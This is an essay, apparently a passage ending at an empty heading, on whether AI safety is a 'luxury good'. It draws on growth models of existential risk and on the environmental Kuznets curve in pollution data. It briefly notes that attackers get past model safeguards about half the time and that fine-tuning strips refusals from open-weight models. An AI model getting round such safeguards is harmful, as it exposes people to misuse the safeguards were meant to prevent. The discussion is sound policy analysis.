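# Is AI safety a luxury good? Whether developers who catch up later will skip safeguards, and what the history of pollution suggests

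## What does it mean to call AI safety a luxury good?

In economics, a luxury good is anything that takes up a larger share of people's income as they get richer. Yachts qualify, but private tuition and foreign holidays may too. Some economists think safety also fits the definition. In *Life and Growth*, Jones (2016) showed that under standard assumptions about preferences, the value of life may rise faster than consumption, leading a society that keeps getting richer to put safety ahead of further growth. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) write in *Existential Risk and Growth*, "Safety is a luxury."

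If they are right, latecomers in AI may treat safety the way many countries treated clean air while they industrialised, as something to buy later. Frontier developers, meaning companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google whose models are among the most capable at a given date, spend part of their money on keeping those models from doing harm. Latecomers reach the same capability some time afterwards, often on a smaller budget.

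Economists call the pollution half of this comparison the environmental Kuznets curve. It is the hypothesis that pollution first rises and then falls as a country's income per person grows, forming an upside-down U on a graph. The curve is named after the economist Simon Kuznets, who suggested in *Economic Growth and Income Inequality* (1955) that incomes grow more unequal while a country industrialises and less unequal later on. He conceded that there was no adequate evidence to check the idea. In 1991 Gene Grossman and Alan Krueger found a similar shape in data on urban air pollution, while studying whether a North American trade agreement would damage Mexico's environment. The World Bank popularised the curve a year later. According to Stern (2015), in *The environmental Kuznets curve after 25 years*, it has since reached introductory textbooks, even though most statistical estimates of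 it are not robust.

### The argument in four steps

Carried over to AI, the reasoning goes like this:

1. An actor's willingness to pay for safety rises with its income.
2. Latecomers have less to spend than frontier developers.
3. Leaving out safeguards saves a developer money or time.
4. So latecomers reach dangerous levels of capability before they choose to pay for safety.

Each of these claims can be false while the others are true. Jones's result, for instance, is about people who weigh their own survival against more consumption. A company doesn't face that choice, so its safety budget may not grow with its revenue the way a household's might grow with its income. And not every latecomer is poor. Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, is one of the largest companies in China.

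Whether a developer saves anything by leaving out safeguards depends on the "safety tax", the field's term for the extra cost, delay or lost performance involved in making a model safer. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), which credits the term to the researcher Paul Christiano, defines it more narrowly as the marginal cost of deploying an AI system aligned with human values instead of an equivalent one that is not. For some safeguards the tax may be close to zero, since training a model to follow instructions reliably also makes it easier to sell. For others it is clearly positive. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a laboratory that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers, so giving more to safety means taking it from one of the other two. If the laboratory takes it from customers, they get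 worse service but new capabilities arrive on schedule. If it takes it from capability research, new capabilities arrive later. The developer therefore gives up money or time, and a latecomer trying to catch up may mind the lost time more.

The conclusion can be false even if the premises are true, because it also depends on timing. It holds only if a developer can afford to build dangerous capabilities while it is still too poor to care about safety. The International AI Safety Report (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. A developer that can spend that much is not poor, although one that builds on someone else's published model can spend far less. Laws or customers may also force a latecomer to adopt safeguards before it would have chosen to pay for them. And some latecomers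 take an interest in safety early. Z.AI, a Chinese developer, worked with Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, on *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a guide to managing the risks of openly released models. Writing a framework costs much less than following one, so this is weak evidence about how Z.AI's own models behave, but a company that regarded safety as a problem for later would be unlikely to help write one.

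### Who the latecomers are and what they might leave out

"Poorer" can describe a country or a company, and a company's wealth often doesn't match its country's. Mistral, in France, and Cohere, in Canada, have far less money than OpenAI despite being in rich countries. Public institutions in Switzerland, one of the richest countries in the world, built the language model Apertus. China's income per person is well below America's, but that is weak evidence of what Alibaba can afford. All of these developers, along with Chinese start-ups such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, count as latecomers here if they reach a given level of capability after the frontier developers did.

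The poorest countries mostly do not develop their own AI models. Grigorian (2026), in *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*, points out that public debt is already high across much of the developing world, which leaves governments little room for expensive AI industrial policy. Grigorian sees a better opportunity in adopting the technology. These countries will therefore mostly use models that others built. They can be harmed by those models, but the developers decide on the safeguards.

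Safeguards are what a developer does to prevent harm from a model. The word covers quite different activities:

- **Testing:** checking before release whether a model can, say, help someone make a weapon, and hiring people to attack it and look for weaknesses.
- **Training:** removing dangerous material from the data and teaching the model to refuse harmful requests.
- **Filters and monitoring:** screening what goes into and comes out of the model, and watching for patterns of abuse.
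- **Security:** protecting the model itself from theft.
- **Limits on release:** deciding who gets access, to which features and how soon.

Developers combine these safeguards because each one can fail. The second key update to the International AI Safety Report (2025) describes tests in which sophisticated attackers could still get past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. Because developers use several safeguards, a latecomer can adopt some and skimp on others. It can train a model to refuse harmful requests but skip the monitoring and test for a week where a frontier developer tests for two months, and the result will look respectable from outside.

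Several of these safeguards disappear when a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model. People often call such models "open source", but as Tse and colleagues note, most come without the training data and training process, so the label is too generous. After the release, the developer cannot see who uses the model, block an abusive user or make anyone install a fix. Users can also remove the refusals by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on their own examples. They may even do this by accident, because harmless training data can weaken the refusals too. The largest models are harder to misuse in this way, since running and retraining them takes a lot of computing power and expertise.

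A developer may have reasons to publish its model's weights that have nothing to do with being poor. Outside researchers can then inspect the model, and small companies and speakers of neglected languages can adapt it. The absence of monitoring on an open-weight model is therefore weak evidence that its developer could not afford monitoring. A country that grows rich can put filters on its power stations and wait for the air to clear, but a developer cannot recall weights that people have already copied, however rich it becomes. For open-weight models, "clean up later" can therefore apply only to the next release.

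### Luxury, normal and inferior goods

The income elasticity of a good is the percentage change in spending on it when income rises by 1%. Suppose an actor with an income of 100 spends 2 on safety, and its income then doubles to 200. Whether safety is a luxury or some other kind of good for that actor depends on how much it now spends on safety.

| Safety spending after income doubles | Share of income (before: 2%) | Income elasticity | Kind of good |
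| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5% | −0.5 | Inferior |
| 3 | 1.5% | 0.5 | Normal, not a luxury |
| 4 | 2% | 1 | Normal, on the borderline |
| 6 | 3% | 2 | Normal and a luxury |

(The elasticities here are the percentage change in spending divided by the 100% change in income. Economists usually work with much smaller changes, which would shift the figures somewhat but leave every row in the same category.)

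A good is normal if people spend more on it as they get richer, so every luxury is also a normal good. An inferior good is one people buy less of as they get richer, like the cheap food a family gives up after a pay rise.

The worry about latecomers can hold even if safety is not a luxury. A model's danger depends on what it can do, and safeguarding it properly may cost about the same whoever built it. If so, the amount a developer spends on safety matters more than the share of its income, and a developer with half the income spends less in every row of the table except the first. An elasticity above 1 makes the problem worse. In the last row, the developer with half the income spends only a third as much.

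### Three reasons for spending less

If a latecomer spends a smaller share of its income on safety than a frontier developer, that could be because safety is a luxury good, but it could also have other causes. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) cites a sharp rise since 1970 in the cost of complying with health, safety and environmental regulations, and treats it as consistent with the idea that societies turn towards safety over time. The rise does fit that idea, but governments also pass such regulations to stop people from harming their neighbours, and the rise does not show how much of it comes from changing priorities.

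Safety is a true luxury if a developer that is short of money values the next model, or next month's payroll, more than a lower chance of harm, but would choose differently if it were richer. The remedy is then more money, whether the developer earns it or someone else provides it. However, in the model in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, subsidizing safety-conscious developers does not reliably make the world safer when their competitors are nearly as safety-conscious.

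Another explanation is that safety has fixed costs, which a small developer has fewer customers to spread over. This effect can be large in power stations. Andreoni and Levinson (2001), in *The simple analytics of the environmental Kuznets curve*, quote an American government study of coal-fired boilers in which removing 90% of the sulphur dioxide cost 3.2 cents per kilowatt-hour at a 25-megawatt boiler and 0.8 cents at a 1,000-megawatt one. The owner of the small boiler might care just as much about clean air but would have to pay four times as much per kilowatt-hour for it.

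Andreoni and Levinson went further and derived the whole rise and fall of pollution from economies of scale in cleaning up, assuming that tastes stay the same at every income. Plassmann and Khanna (2006) later corrected them on an important point in *A note on 'the simple analytics of the Environmental Kuznets Curve'*. The result depends on how economies of scale in cleaning up compare with those in polluting. Even with this correction, the lesson for AI is that a latecomer with few safeguards may have the same priorities as a frontier developer but have to pay more for them. If so, it makes sense to share the costs, for example by publishing tests and filters that any developer can use.

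AI safety also involves externalities, which are harms or benefits that fall on people other than those who decide. A developer that pays for safeguards bears the whole cost, while most of the people it protects are strangers, many of them abroad. The International AI Safety Report describes the same problem for governments, which struggle to deal with harms that cross borders and with firms that move to escape strict rules. People also tend to underpay for public goods, which are available to everyone and which one person can use without leaving less for others. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025) considers how closely AI safety fits that description.

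It is less obvious why externalities should affect poorer actors more, since a rich developer also has an incentive to let strangers carry the risk. When Andreoni and Levinson put many people into their model, everyone cleaned up too little at every level of income, but the curve kept its shape. The usual explanation is that rich countries have regulators and courts that can make polluters pay. Among companies, a small firm may also have less reputation to lose and fewer assets for a court to seize. Either way, growth alone does not fix the problem. A rule, a liability law or an international agreement helps if it makes the developer answer for the harm.

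These explanations can all be true of the same company, and a small safety budget does not show which ones apply. It is easier to tell when circumstances change. Suppose a research institute offers every developer a well-tested filter for free. A latecomer held back by fixed costs should install it at once. One with more urgent priorities might install it too, provided it does not slow the model down or annoy customers. If a latecomer turns down a free filter without those drawbacks, its income was probably not the obstacle.

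## Why would an actor spend more on safety as it grows richer?

The usual explanation is that extra consumption becomes less valuable as people get richer, while extra years of life do not. A second car improves a family's life less than the first did, but being richer makes each extra year of life more comfortable. As its income grows, the family becomes willing to give up more consumption for the same reduction in risk. Safety is a luxury only if the family also gives up a larger share of its income, which depends on how fast the value of extra consumption falls.

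Economists use a number called gamma (γ) to measure how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they consume more. If γ is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much, so a 1% pay rise is worth the same to everyone. If γ is 2, the extra dollar is worth a quarter as much to the richer person, and a 1% pay rise is worth half as much.

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023; journal version 2024) analyzes how long society should run a hypothetical AI that raises everyone's consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and the average person consumes about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption. This ratio rises as people get richer. In this model, society should run the AI until the ratio reaches ten, which is the 10% growth divided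 by the 1% risk.

| γ | Years society should run the AI | Consumption afterwards | Chance of extinction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

Jones made up the 1% risk for illustration. If the risk is 2% a year, the threshold falls from ten to five. A year of life is already worth six, so society should never switch the AI on for any of these values of γ.

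Jones adds that poorer people would accept bigger gambles. If γ is 2, his formula implies that a year of life is worth roughly 2.5 years of consumption to someone who consumes half as much as the average American. That person would accept a risk of up to about 4% a year in return for the growth, while the average American would accept up to about 1.7%. If γ is 1, the poorer person would accept only up to about 1.9%, so halving someone's consumption hardly changes the risk they would take.

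Getting richer does not make a society more cautious about every technology. If AI also cures diseases, it offers people longer lives as well as more consumption. A rich society values longer lives highly, so it may accept quite a large risk of extinction to get them.

### One planner and a growing economy

Jones's society makes a single decision. Trammell and Aschenbrenner let technology grow forever and work out what happens to the risk over centuries. The equations below come from the December 2024 version of their paper. They imagine a planner who decides, on behalf of all humanity, how much consumption to give up for safety at each moment. Consumption is

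C = A·x

where A is the level of technology, measured by the most that people could consume, and x is the share of it that they do consume. The rest goes on safety. That can mean paying for something, such as a system that detects new diseases early, or doing without something, such as a profitable but risky way of making goods.

The hazard rate is the chance per year of an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss. It is

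hazard = δ̄·A^α·x^β

Here δ̄ sets the overall scale of the hazard. The exponent α measures how quickly the hazard grows with technology, so if α is 1, doubling the level of technology doubles the hazard. The exponent β measures how sharply the hazard falls when consumption is held below its maximum. If β is 2, consuming half of what is possible cuts the hazard to a quarter.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that β is larger than α, so the planner can always make the world safer by holding consumption constant and spending all further growth on safety. With the values just given, the hazard halves if technology doubles while consumption stays the same.

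Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that much of this comes from earlier work. Nancy Stokey's *Are There Limits to Growth?* (1998) used a very similar equation for pollution and found that environmental damage rises and then falls as an economy develops. Jones's *Life and Growth* supplied the idea that life becomes more valuable relative to consumption. Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves worked out how the hazard changes over time and under what conditions humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely.

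The planner compares the benefit of consuming slightly more with the harm from the extra risk. Once it is worth spending anything on safety, the two have to be equal:

C^(1−γ) = β × hazard × v

The left side is the benefit of a small percentage increase in consumption. The right side is the expected harm, where v is the value of humanity's future.

At first the benefit is much larger than the harm. People are poor, so extra consumption is worth a lot to them, and their technology is not yet very dangerous. The planner therefore sets x to 1 and spends nothing on safety. As technology advances, the hazard rises, the future becomes more valuable, and extra consumption becomes less valuable. Eventually the harm equals the benefit, and from then on the planner gives up a growing share of consumption for safety.

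In their main simulation, Trammell and Aschenbrenner set γ to 1.5, growth to 2% a year, α to 1 and β to 2. The first year can be read as 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers became possible. The hazard rises by 2% a year, reaches about 0.1% a year in the present and peaks at just under 0.2% around the middle of this century. Then the planner starts spending on safety. In the long run, by their formulas, x falls by 1.2% a year, consumption still grows by 0.8% a year and the hazard falls by about 0.4% a year. From the present, humanity has about a 65% chance of surviving forever.

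The hazard falls much more slowly than it rises. It doubles in 35 years when rising at 2% a year, but takes about 170 years to halve when falling at 0.4% a year.

Safety is a luxury throughout the second phase, since the planner spends a growing share of income on it. The share grows partly because people are getting richer and partly because technology is getting more dangerous, which would lead the planner to spend more on safety even if people were no richer. With these parameters, the growing danger accounts for about two-thirds of the long-run fall in x and the growing wealth for about a third.

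The planner spends nothing on safety while the hazard is rising. This is odd, because real societies have begun spending to prevent catastrophes while the risk was arguably still going up. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this feature "potentially unappealing" and trace it to their assumption that the first dollar of safety spending has only a limited effect. If the first few dollars are extremely effective, the planner spends a little from the start, and the long-run results stay the same.

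The value of β is also open to question, because they chose α and β partly to make the graph easy to read. In an appendix they try to estimate β from the work of Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that well-targeted spending of $400 billion over a decade would cut the chance of a catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points, from 1.85%. This would remove about a twentieth of the risk and cost less than a thousandth of the world's consumption, which implies a β of at least 87. If β is that high, safety is cheap for the risk it removes, and the planner in the simulation would have started paying for it in the first year.

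### Why survival requires γ above 1

If the hazard falls too slowly, the small yearly risks still add up to near-certain catastrophe over a long enough time. Humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if the sum of all future hazards is finite.

The planner's equation shows when that happens. If γ is above 1, the left side, C^(1−γ), shrinks as consumption grows. The value of the future levels off, because even infinite consumption would give people only limited satisfaction, so the hazard has to shrink too. When γ is 1.5, the hazard halves every time consumption quadruples. Because consumption grows at a steady rate, the hazard also falls at a steady rate, and its total over all time is finite.

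If γ is exactly 1, a 1% rise in consumption is worth the same however rich people become. The hazard still falls towards zero, but only in inverse proportion to the time that has passed, so each halving takes twice as long as the last. The cumulative hazard then grows without limit, which makes a catastrophe certain eventually. If γ is below 1, the hazard settles at a level above zero.

In all of these cases, the planner gives up a growing share of consumption for safety. Safety can therefore be a luxury in the economist's sense even in a world that is still doomed, because survival depends on how fast safety spending grows compared with the danger.

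Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose 1.5 as a central estimate from macroeconomics, where economists infer γ from choices such as how people save, invest and respond to wages. Those choices mostly involve ordinary amounts of money, so the same number may not describe how a much richer civilisation would weigh its comforts against its survival.

### What changed in the December 2025 revision

The 2024 version concluded that speeding up technological progress usually lowers the total risk, because humanity spends less time in the dangerous period and sooner becomes rich enough to care about safety. In the simulation, a sudden ten-year leap in progress raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points.

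In the December 2025 revision, Trammell and Aschenbrenner shift the emphasis to the growth rate that minimises total risk, which they find is typically positive and "may easily be high". Below that rate, faster growth increases consumption and reduces risk. They also criticise earlier studies for assuming that a world without growth would be perfectly safe, even though some dangerous technologies already exist.

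The revision distinguishes the risk from existing technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from the risk of developing new ones. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary, quotes a passage on how the two interact. If running many experiments at once is more dangerous than running them one after another, faster growth adds to the risk of developing new technologies, and there can be a speed beyond which going faster makes things worse. That speed is above zero as long as existing technologies pose any risk.

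2PM takes this as a case against slowing down in general. Trammell and Aschenbrenner were more careful in 2024, when they wrote that their results are not an argument against regulating risky technologies. In their model, growth makes the world safer largely because it brings strict regulation sooner.

The revised abstract still describes a Kuznets curve in which wealth makes a planner more willing to pay for safety.

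### A latecomer with the frontier's technology

In the planner's economy, A measures both wealth and danger, so people never get a dangerous technology without the income that goes with it. A latecomer might get the technology without the income, because it can copy from someone richer.

The following example is the author's own. It keeps Trammell and Aschenbrenner's equation but separates the two roles of A. The latecomer has the frontier's technology, so the danger is the same for any given x, but it has its own income, Y, and consumes Y·x. It also counts only a share, s, of the harm that a catastrophe would do. An actor at the frontier, for comparison, counts all of it. The latecomer's best choice of x satisfies

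(Y·x)^(1−γ) = s·β·δ̄·A^α·x^β·v

If γ is 1.5, β is 2 and the value of the future, v, is the same for both actors, then x is proportional to Y^(−0.2) and to s^(−0.4). The hazard depends on the square of x, which doubles both exponents.

| Latecomer | x compared with the frontier | Hazard compared with the frontier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A tenth of the income, counts all the harm | 1.6 times | 2.5 times |
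| The same income, counts a tenth of the harm | 2.5 times | 6.3 times |
| A tenth of the income, counts a tenth of the harm | 4 times | 16 times |

The externality therefore raises the hazard more than poverty does. Being ten times poorer raises it about as much as ignoring two-thirds of the harm would. Poverty has a fairly modest effect because the latecomer faces the same dangerous technology as the frontier actor, and the planner grew more cautious mostly in response to danger.

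This ranking holds only if γ is below 2. At 2, poverty and the externality do equal damage, and above 2, poverty does more. Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe estimates of 2 or less as standard in macroeconomics, so the ranking is plausible but not certain.

The example also assumes that the frontier actor gives up much of what it could consume. A latecomer cannot consume more than everything it has, so x cannot go above 1. The last row of the table therefore holds only if the frontier actor consumes no more than about a quarter of what it could. If it gives up only 10%, the latecomer drops safety altogether in every row, and the hazard is only about 1.2 times as high. This limit matters much less if restraint is as effective as the estimate from Shulman and Thornley's work implies (β = 87). The frontier actor then needs to give up only about 4%, and the first two hazard figures rise to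 about 3 and 10.

Holding the value of the future fixed is the most questionable step. A latecomer that expects to catch up soon may value its future about as much as a frontier actor does, but one that expects to stay poor has less to lose. So does an impatient actor. In the model, an actor that discounts the future by 20% a year instead of 2% values it about a tenth as much in the long run, which has the same effect as counting a tenth of the harm. A start-up that may run out of money next year could easily be that impatient. If so, being short of money does more harm than the table suggests, because it also makes the company care less about the future.

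Real actors probably count little of the harm. In *The economics of human extinction* (2026), an Australian Treasury lecture, the economist and government minister Andrew Leigh points out that the people with the most to lose from extinction have not been born. They cannot vote, sue or buy insurance, so their interests count only as far as people alive today care about them. Leigh also argues that inventors have stronger reasons to work on powerful technologies than on defences against them, because a new capability brings its developer profits or a strategic advantage, while much of the benefit of a new defence goes to rivals and future generations.

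All of this applies to frontier developers too, so the externality is a reason to worry about latecomers in particular only if latecomers take even less of the harm into account.

### Do people treat safety as a luxury?

One way to test the premise is to look at the value of a statistical life, which economists derive from what people will pay to avoid small risks of death. If people will pay $10,000 each to avoid a 1 in 1,000 risk of death, the value of a statistical life is $10 million. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, notes that American policymakers use a figure of around $10 million. That figure implies that the average American would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death, which is more than the country's annual output per person.

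For safety to be a luxury, this value has to rise faster than income, which means its income elasticity must be above 1. For someone who values a year of life at six years of consumption, Jones's earlier formula predicts an elasticity of about 1.2 if γ is 1, 1.7 if γ is 1.5 and 2.2 if γ is 2. An elasticity below 1 would be evidence against the whole family of models, or at least against the idea that they describe how people behave.

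Estimates of the elasticity depend on whom economists compare. They can compare people in the same country who have different incomes in the same year, for example by looking at how much extra pay workers demand for dangerous jobs. These workers live under the same safety laws and use many of the same hospitals, so differences in laws and medical care distort the comparison less. But a person's income in one year is a poor measure of how rich they are over a lifetime. Someone who has had a bad year does not value their life much less, and this lowers the estimate.

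Comparisons across countries involve much larger and more lasting differences in income. But countries also differ in laws, health care, life expectancy and how well risks are measured, and these differences are hard to separate from the effect of income.

Economists who follow one country over time see what happens as a whole society gets richer, which is closest to the planner's story. However, people also learn more about risks over the decades and come to expect more protection from their governments. An economist who attributes the effects of these changes to income will overestimate the elasticity.

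For predicting what latecomers will do, a comparison of richer and poorer actors at the same date is more relevant than one country's history. Actors at the same date know about the same dangers, so general progress in understanding those dangers cannot explain any difference in their spending on safety. A society can become more safety-conscious over the decades even if its poorer members care almost as much about safety as its richer ones at any given time.

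People cannot choose how much of an environmental good such as clean air to buy, so economists usually ask how much they would pay for a fixed improvement. The income elasticity of that payment differs from the income elasticity of demand, which defines a luxury. Suppose demand for a good rises by 1.5% when income rises by 1%, and falls by 2% when the price rises by 1%. The good is a luxury because demand grows faster than income, but the amount people would pay for one more unit rises by only 0.75% for each 1% of extra income. Economists can therefore find an elasticity below 1 in a survey even when the good is a luxury.

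Broader trends fit the theory but do not prove it. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* cites health care, where higher prices do not seem to explain all of the growth in spending. People appear to be using more health care as they get richer. But health care also works much better than it did a century ago, which is a good reason to buy more of it at any income.

Spending on existential risk itself is harder to interpret. Trammell and Aschenbrenner quote an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing it in 2020, a little over a dollar for every million dollars of consumption. They consider this a large underestimate of the true sacrifice, since it leaves out the cost of regulation and most work that also prevents smaller disasters. They also note that the share has grown from nothing, because 300 years ago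 hardly anyone thought humans could destroy themselves. The share would grow if safety were a luxury, but it would also grow if people simply learned of a new danger.

The response to Covid-19 suggests that societies sometimes spend less on safety than their citizens' own choices imply. Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of a year's output to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. At $10 million a life, removing that risk would have been worth $30,000 per person, while 4% of output came to less than $4,000 per person. The comparison is rough, since the measures prevented only some of the deaths and many of the people most at risk were old. Still, the United States is one of the world's richest countries, and it spent far less than its high value of life would suggest.

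Richer people seem to spend more dollars on safety, which is enough to support the weaker form of the worry about latecomers. The evidence that they spend a larger share of their income on it is less convincing. None of these comparisons involves a company setting its safety budget.

### Objections to the planner

The philosopher David Thorstad considers the Kuznets curve the best argument that humanity is passing through a temporary "time of perils", but it does not persuade him. A forum post titled *Summary* sets out the main objection. In the first draft of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper, which Aschenbrenner wrote alone in 2019, the danger comes from how much people consume, but Thorstad thinks the worst risks come from new technologies. A society that consumed less but kept inventing would then not be much safer, so there would be little reason to expect its growing wealth to protect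 it.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that their newer model withstands this criticism because the hazard in it depends directly on the level of technology, and rises as technology advances unless the planner acts to prevent it. This answers the objection as Thorstad made it, but a version of the worry remains. The model still assumes that β is larger than α, so the planner can always spend enough on safety to offset the hazard that new technology adds. If that assumption is false, the hazard keeps rising unless people give up ever more of their existing consumption. Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that a catastrophe would then be unavoidable unless consumption fell to zero, which they regard as another way for civilisation to end.

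No one knows which exponent is larger for AI, and both may change. Safety techniques could be weak now and become powerful once the technology matures, or the reverse. The appendix relaxes the assumption of fixed exponents and shows that the hazard still falls to zero under much more general conditions, as long as consumption keeps growing without limit. Even then, the hazard may fall too slowly for humanity to survive.

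Another objection is that no planner exists. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of the 2019 draft, Shulman argued that rivalry can drive countries to take risks however rich they are. A government that fears conquest will pay for dangerous weapons whether its citizens are rich or poor. On this view, the level of consumption is not the main problem, because the world could be both rich and safe if the rivalry ended and people understood the risks. How rivalry affects AI developers depends on what each gains by moving first.

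Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also expect that a lack of coordination could stop the curve from turning down. They add that if developers fix the values of a very powerful AI before people realise that economic growth is raising the risk, the AI may underestimate the danger, and the safety spending may never come.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that real policy may be far from optimal, and they cite Shulman and Thornley, who argue that it is. But they say growth still has a large hidden benefit as long as governments will eventually weigh safety against consumption properly. They write that slower growth would be safer only if the policy failure were both severe and lasting.

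Their paper contains an example of such a failure. Suppose that safety measures improve on a fixed timetable, regardless of technology, so that the hazard at any moment is proportional to the level of technology divided by the square of the time elapsed. If technology grows slowly enough, the total risk is finite and humanity may survive. If it grows somewhat faster, the total risk increases without limit and a catastrophe becomes certain. A latecomer could be in a similar position, because it can obtain a more capable model in a few months by copying others but may need years to build a safety team or to become rich enough to want one.

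## Does pollution fall as countries grow richer?

There are no past human extinctions to test the planner's model against, but economists have spent 35 years testing a similar prediction about air pollution. They agree that some kinds have fallen steeply in rich countries, but disagree about how much income contributed to the decline.

For their study of the North American Free Trade Agreement, Grossman and Krueger compared incomes with air monitor readings from 1977 to 1988 in up to 52 cities in as many as 32 countries. Sulphur dioxide and smoke tended to be worst where income was about $4,000 to $5,000 per person (in 1985 dollars), and lower in poorer and richer places. Mexico's income was roughly in that range at the time, according to *International Trade and the Environment* (Cherniwchan and Taylor, 2021). Grossman and Krueger concluded that growth from the agreement could well make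 Mexico's air cleaner.

The World Bank argued in its 1992 *World Development Report* that as people's incomes rise, they demand a better environment and have more money to pay for it. The economist Wilfred Beckerman went further that year, writing that the best, and probably the only, way for most countries to get a decent environment was to become rich.

The Bank's own background research had much more mixed results. Nemat Shafik had studied ten measures of environmental quality and found that urban air pollution followed the curve, peaking at incomes between $3,000 and $4,000. Access to clean water and sanitation improved steadily with income. Rivers got dirtier as countries grew richer, household waste and carbon dioxide per person kept rising, and deforestation had no clear relation to income.

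### How economists estimate the curve

Most later studies use some version of this equation:

ln(E) = country effect + year effect + β₁·ln(Y) + β₂·(ln Y)² + error

E is pollution, measured either as emissions per person or as concentration in the air, and Y is income per person. (β₁ and β₂ are unrelated to the β in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model.) The country effect allows one country to be dirtier than another at every income, perhaps because it has a lot of coal. The year effect captures changes that affect all countries at once, such as the invention of a better filter.

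In this equation, a 1% rise in income changes pollution by β₁ + 2β₂·ln(Y) per cent. If β₁ is positive and β₂ is negative, growth adds to pollution in poor countries and reduces it in rich ones. The turning point is the income at which the effect is zero:

Y* = exp(−β₁ / (2β₂))

Suppose β₁ is 4 and β₂ is −0.2. The turning point is then exp(10), or about $22,000. Growth of 1% raises pollution by 0.8% in a country with an income of $3,000 and lowers it by 0.24% in a country with an income of $40,000.

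The turning point is very sensitive to β₂. If β₂ is −0.22 instead of −0.2, the turning point falls to about $8,900, and if it is −0.18, the turning point rises to about $67,000. A small error in β₂ can therefore change the estimated number of countries past their peak from many to hardly any.

The equation also assumes that growth has the same percentage effect on pollution in every country with the same income. Pollution in a country that reaches $5,000 per person today should respond to growth just as it did in a country that reached $5,000 decades earlier, apart from changes that affect the whole world equally. Predicting what latecomers will do from what early industrialisers did requires an assumption like this.

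### Turning points from $5,000 to $100,000

An earlier survey, *The Environmental Kuznets Curve* (Stern, 2003), lists estimates for sulphur dioxide, which comes mostly from burning coal and oil. The list includes studies by Thomas Selden and Daqing Song, John List and Craig Gallet, and Stern himself with Michael Common. Their estimates differ enormously.

| Study | What it measured | Where | Turning point (1990 dollars) |
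| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grossman and Krueger | Concentrations | Cities in up to 32 countries | $4,772 to $5,965 |
| Selden and Song | Emissions | 30 countries, mostly rich | $10,391 to $10,620 |
| List and Gallet | Emissions | American states, 1929–94 | $22,675 |
| Stern and Common | Emissions | 73 rich and poor countries | $101,166 |

Part of the difference arises because some researchers measured the emissions a country puts into the air, while others measured concentrations in the air people breathe in a particular place. Early in a country's development, factories and people crowd into a few cities. Later they spread out, so the air at a city monitor can improve while the country's total emissions keep rising. Selden and Song also found high turning points for other emissions, from about $7,100 for carbon monoxide to $13,400 for nitrogen oxides.

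The choice of countries matters even more. Stern and Common found a turning point of about $9,000 when they looked only at members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, but over $100,000 when they used the whole sample. No country in their data came close to that income. The low turning points came from countries that had already cleaned up, so they were a poor guide to what was happening elsewhere.

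A turning point can also be statistically significant but too high to matter in practice. Stern cites a 2014 study by Gregory Chow and Jie Li, who presented their results as conclusive evidence of a curve for carbon dioxide. Their coefficient on squared income was negative and highly significant, but the average turning point in their sample was an income of $378,000 per person.

Harbaugh, Levinson and Wilson (2002), in *Reexamining the Empirical Evidence for an Environmental Kuznets Curve*, returned to the city monitoring data that Grossman and Krueger had used. By then the database contained many corrections and additions, and some of the corrections were large. Among the 485 sulphur dioxide readings that Harbaugh and colleagues could match most confidently, the correlation between the old and new figures was only about 0.75. In the smoke data, 76 of the original 488 entries were obvious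 duplicates.

They ran the same regression on each version of the sulphur dioxide data. With the original figures, pollution peaked at an income of about $4,000. With the corrected figures for the same cities and years, it peaked at about $13,700. When they added the new cities and extended the period to 1971–92, the peak moved to about $20,000. The richest country in the data had an income of about $18,000, so by this last estimate none of the countries had reached the peak.

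With the corrected data, the curve also changed shape. Pollution fell at low incomes, rose from about $7,000 and fell again only after $13,700. On the original curve, pollution had been falling fastest near $7,000.

Their results depended heavily on which countries they included. Without the United States and Canada, sulphur dioxide fell steadily as income rose. With only those two countries, it rose steadily with income, even though the air in both had been getting cleaner. This happened because their regression also contained a time trend, which accounted for the improvement and left a positive relation between income and pollution. Income and time usually rise together, so it is hard to tell which of them reduced pollution.

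Harbaugh and colleagues thought the data could not show whether growth makes the air cleaner or dirtier. They allowed that most countries might not yet be rich enough to show a downturn in pollution, or that the monitors might be too few and too inaccurate to detect one. Smoke still followed an upside-down U in both the old and the new data, with a peak at about $6,000, although the peak moved when they changed the equation.

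Cherniwchan and Taylor consider most criticism of Grossman and Krueger misplaced. They concede that comparisons between countries only sometimes support the curve, but note that emissions of several major pollutants in the United States rose and then fell between 1948 and 1998 while incomes grew steadily. Many European countries have a similar history. This is good evidence that pollution can fall in a growing economy, and Harbaugh and colleagues also accept that it can. It does not show that emissions in other countries will start to fall at the same income, or that income caused the fall.

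### Curves in unrelated numbers

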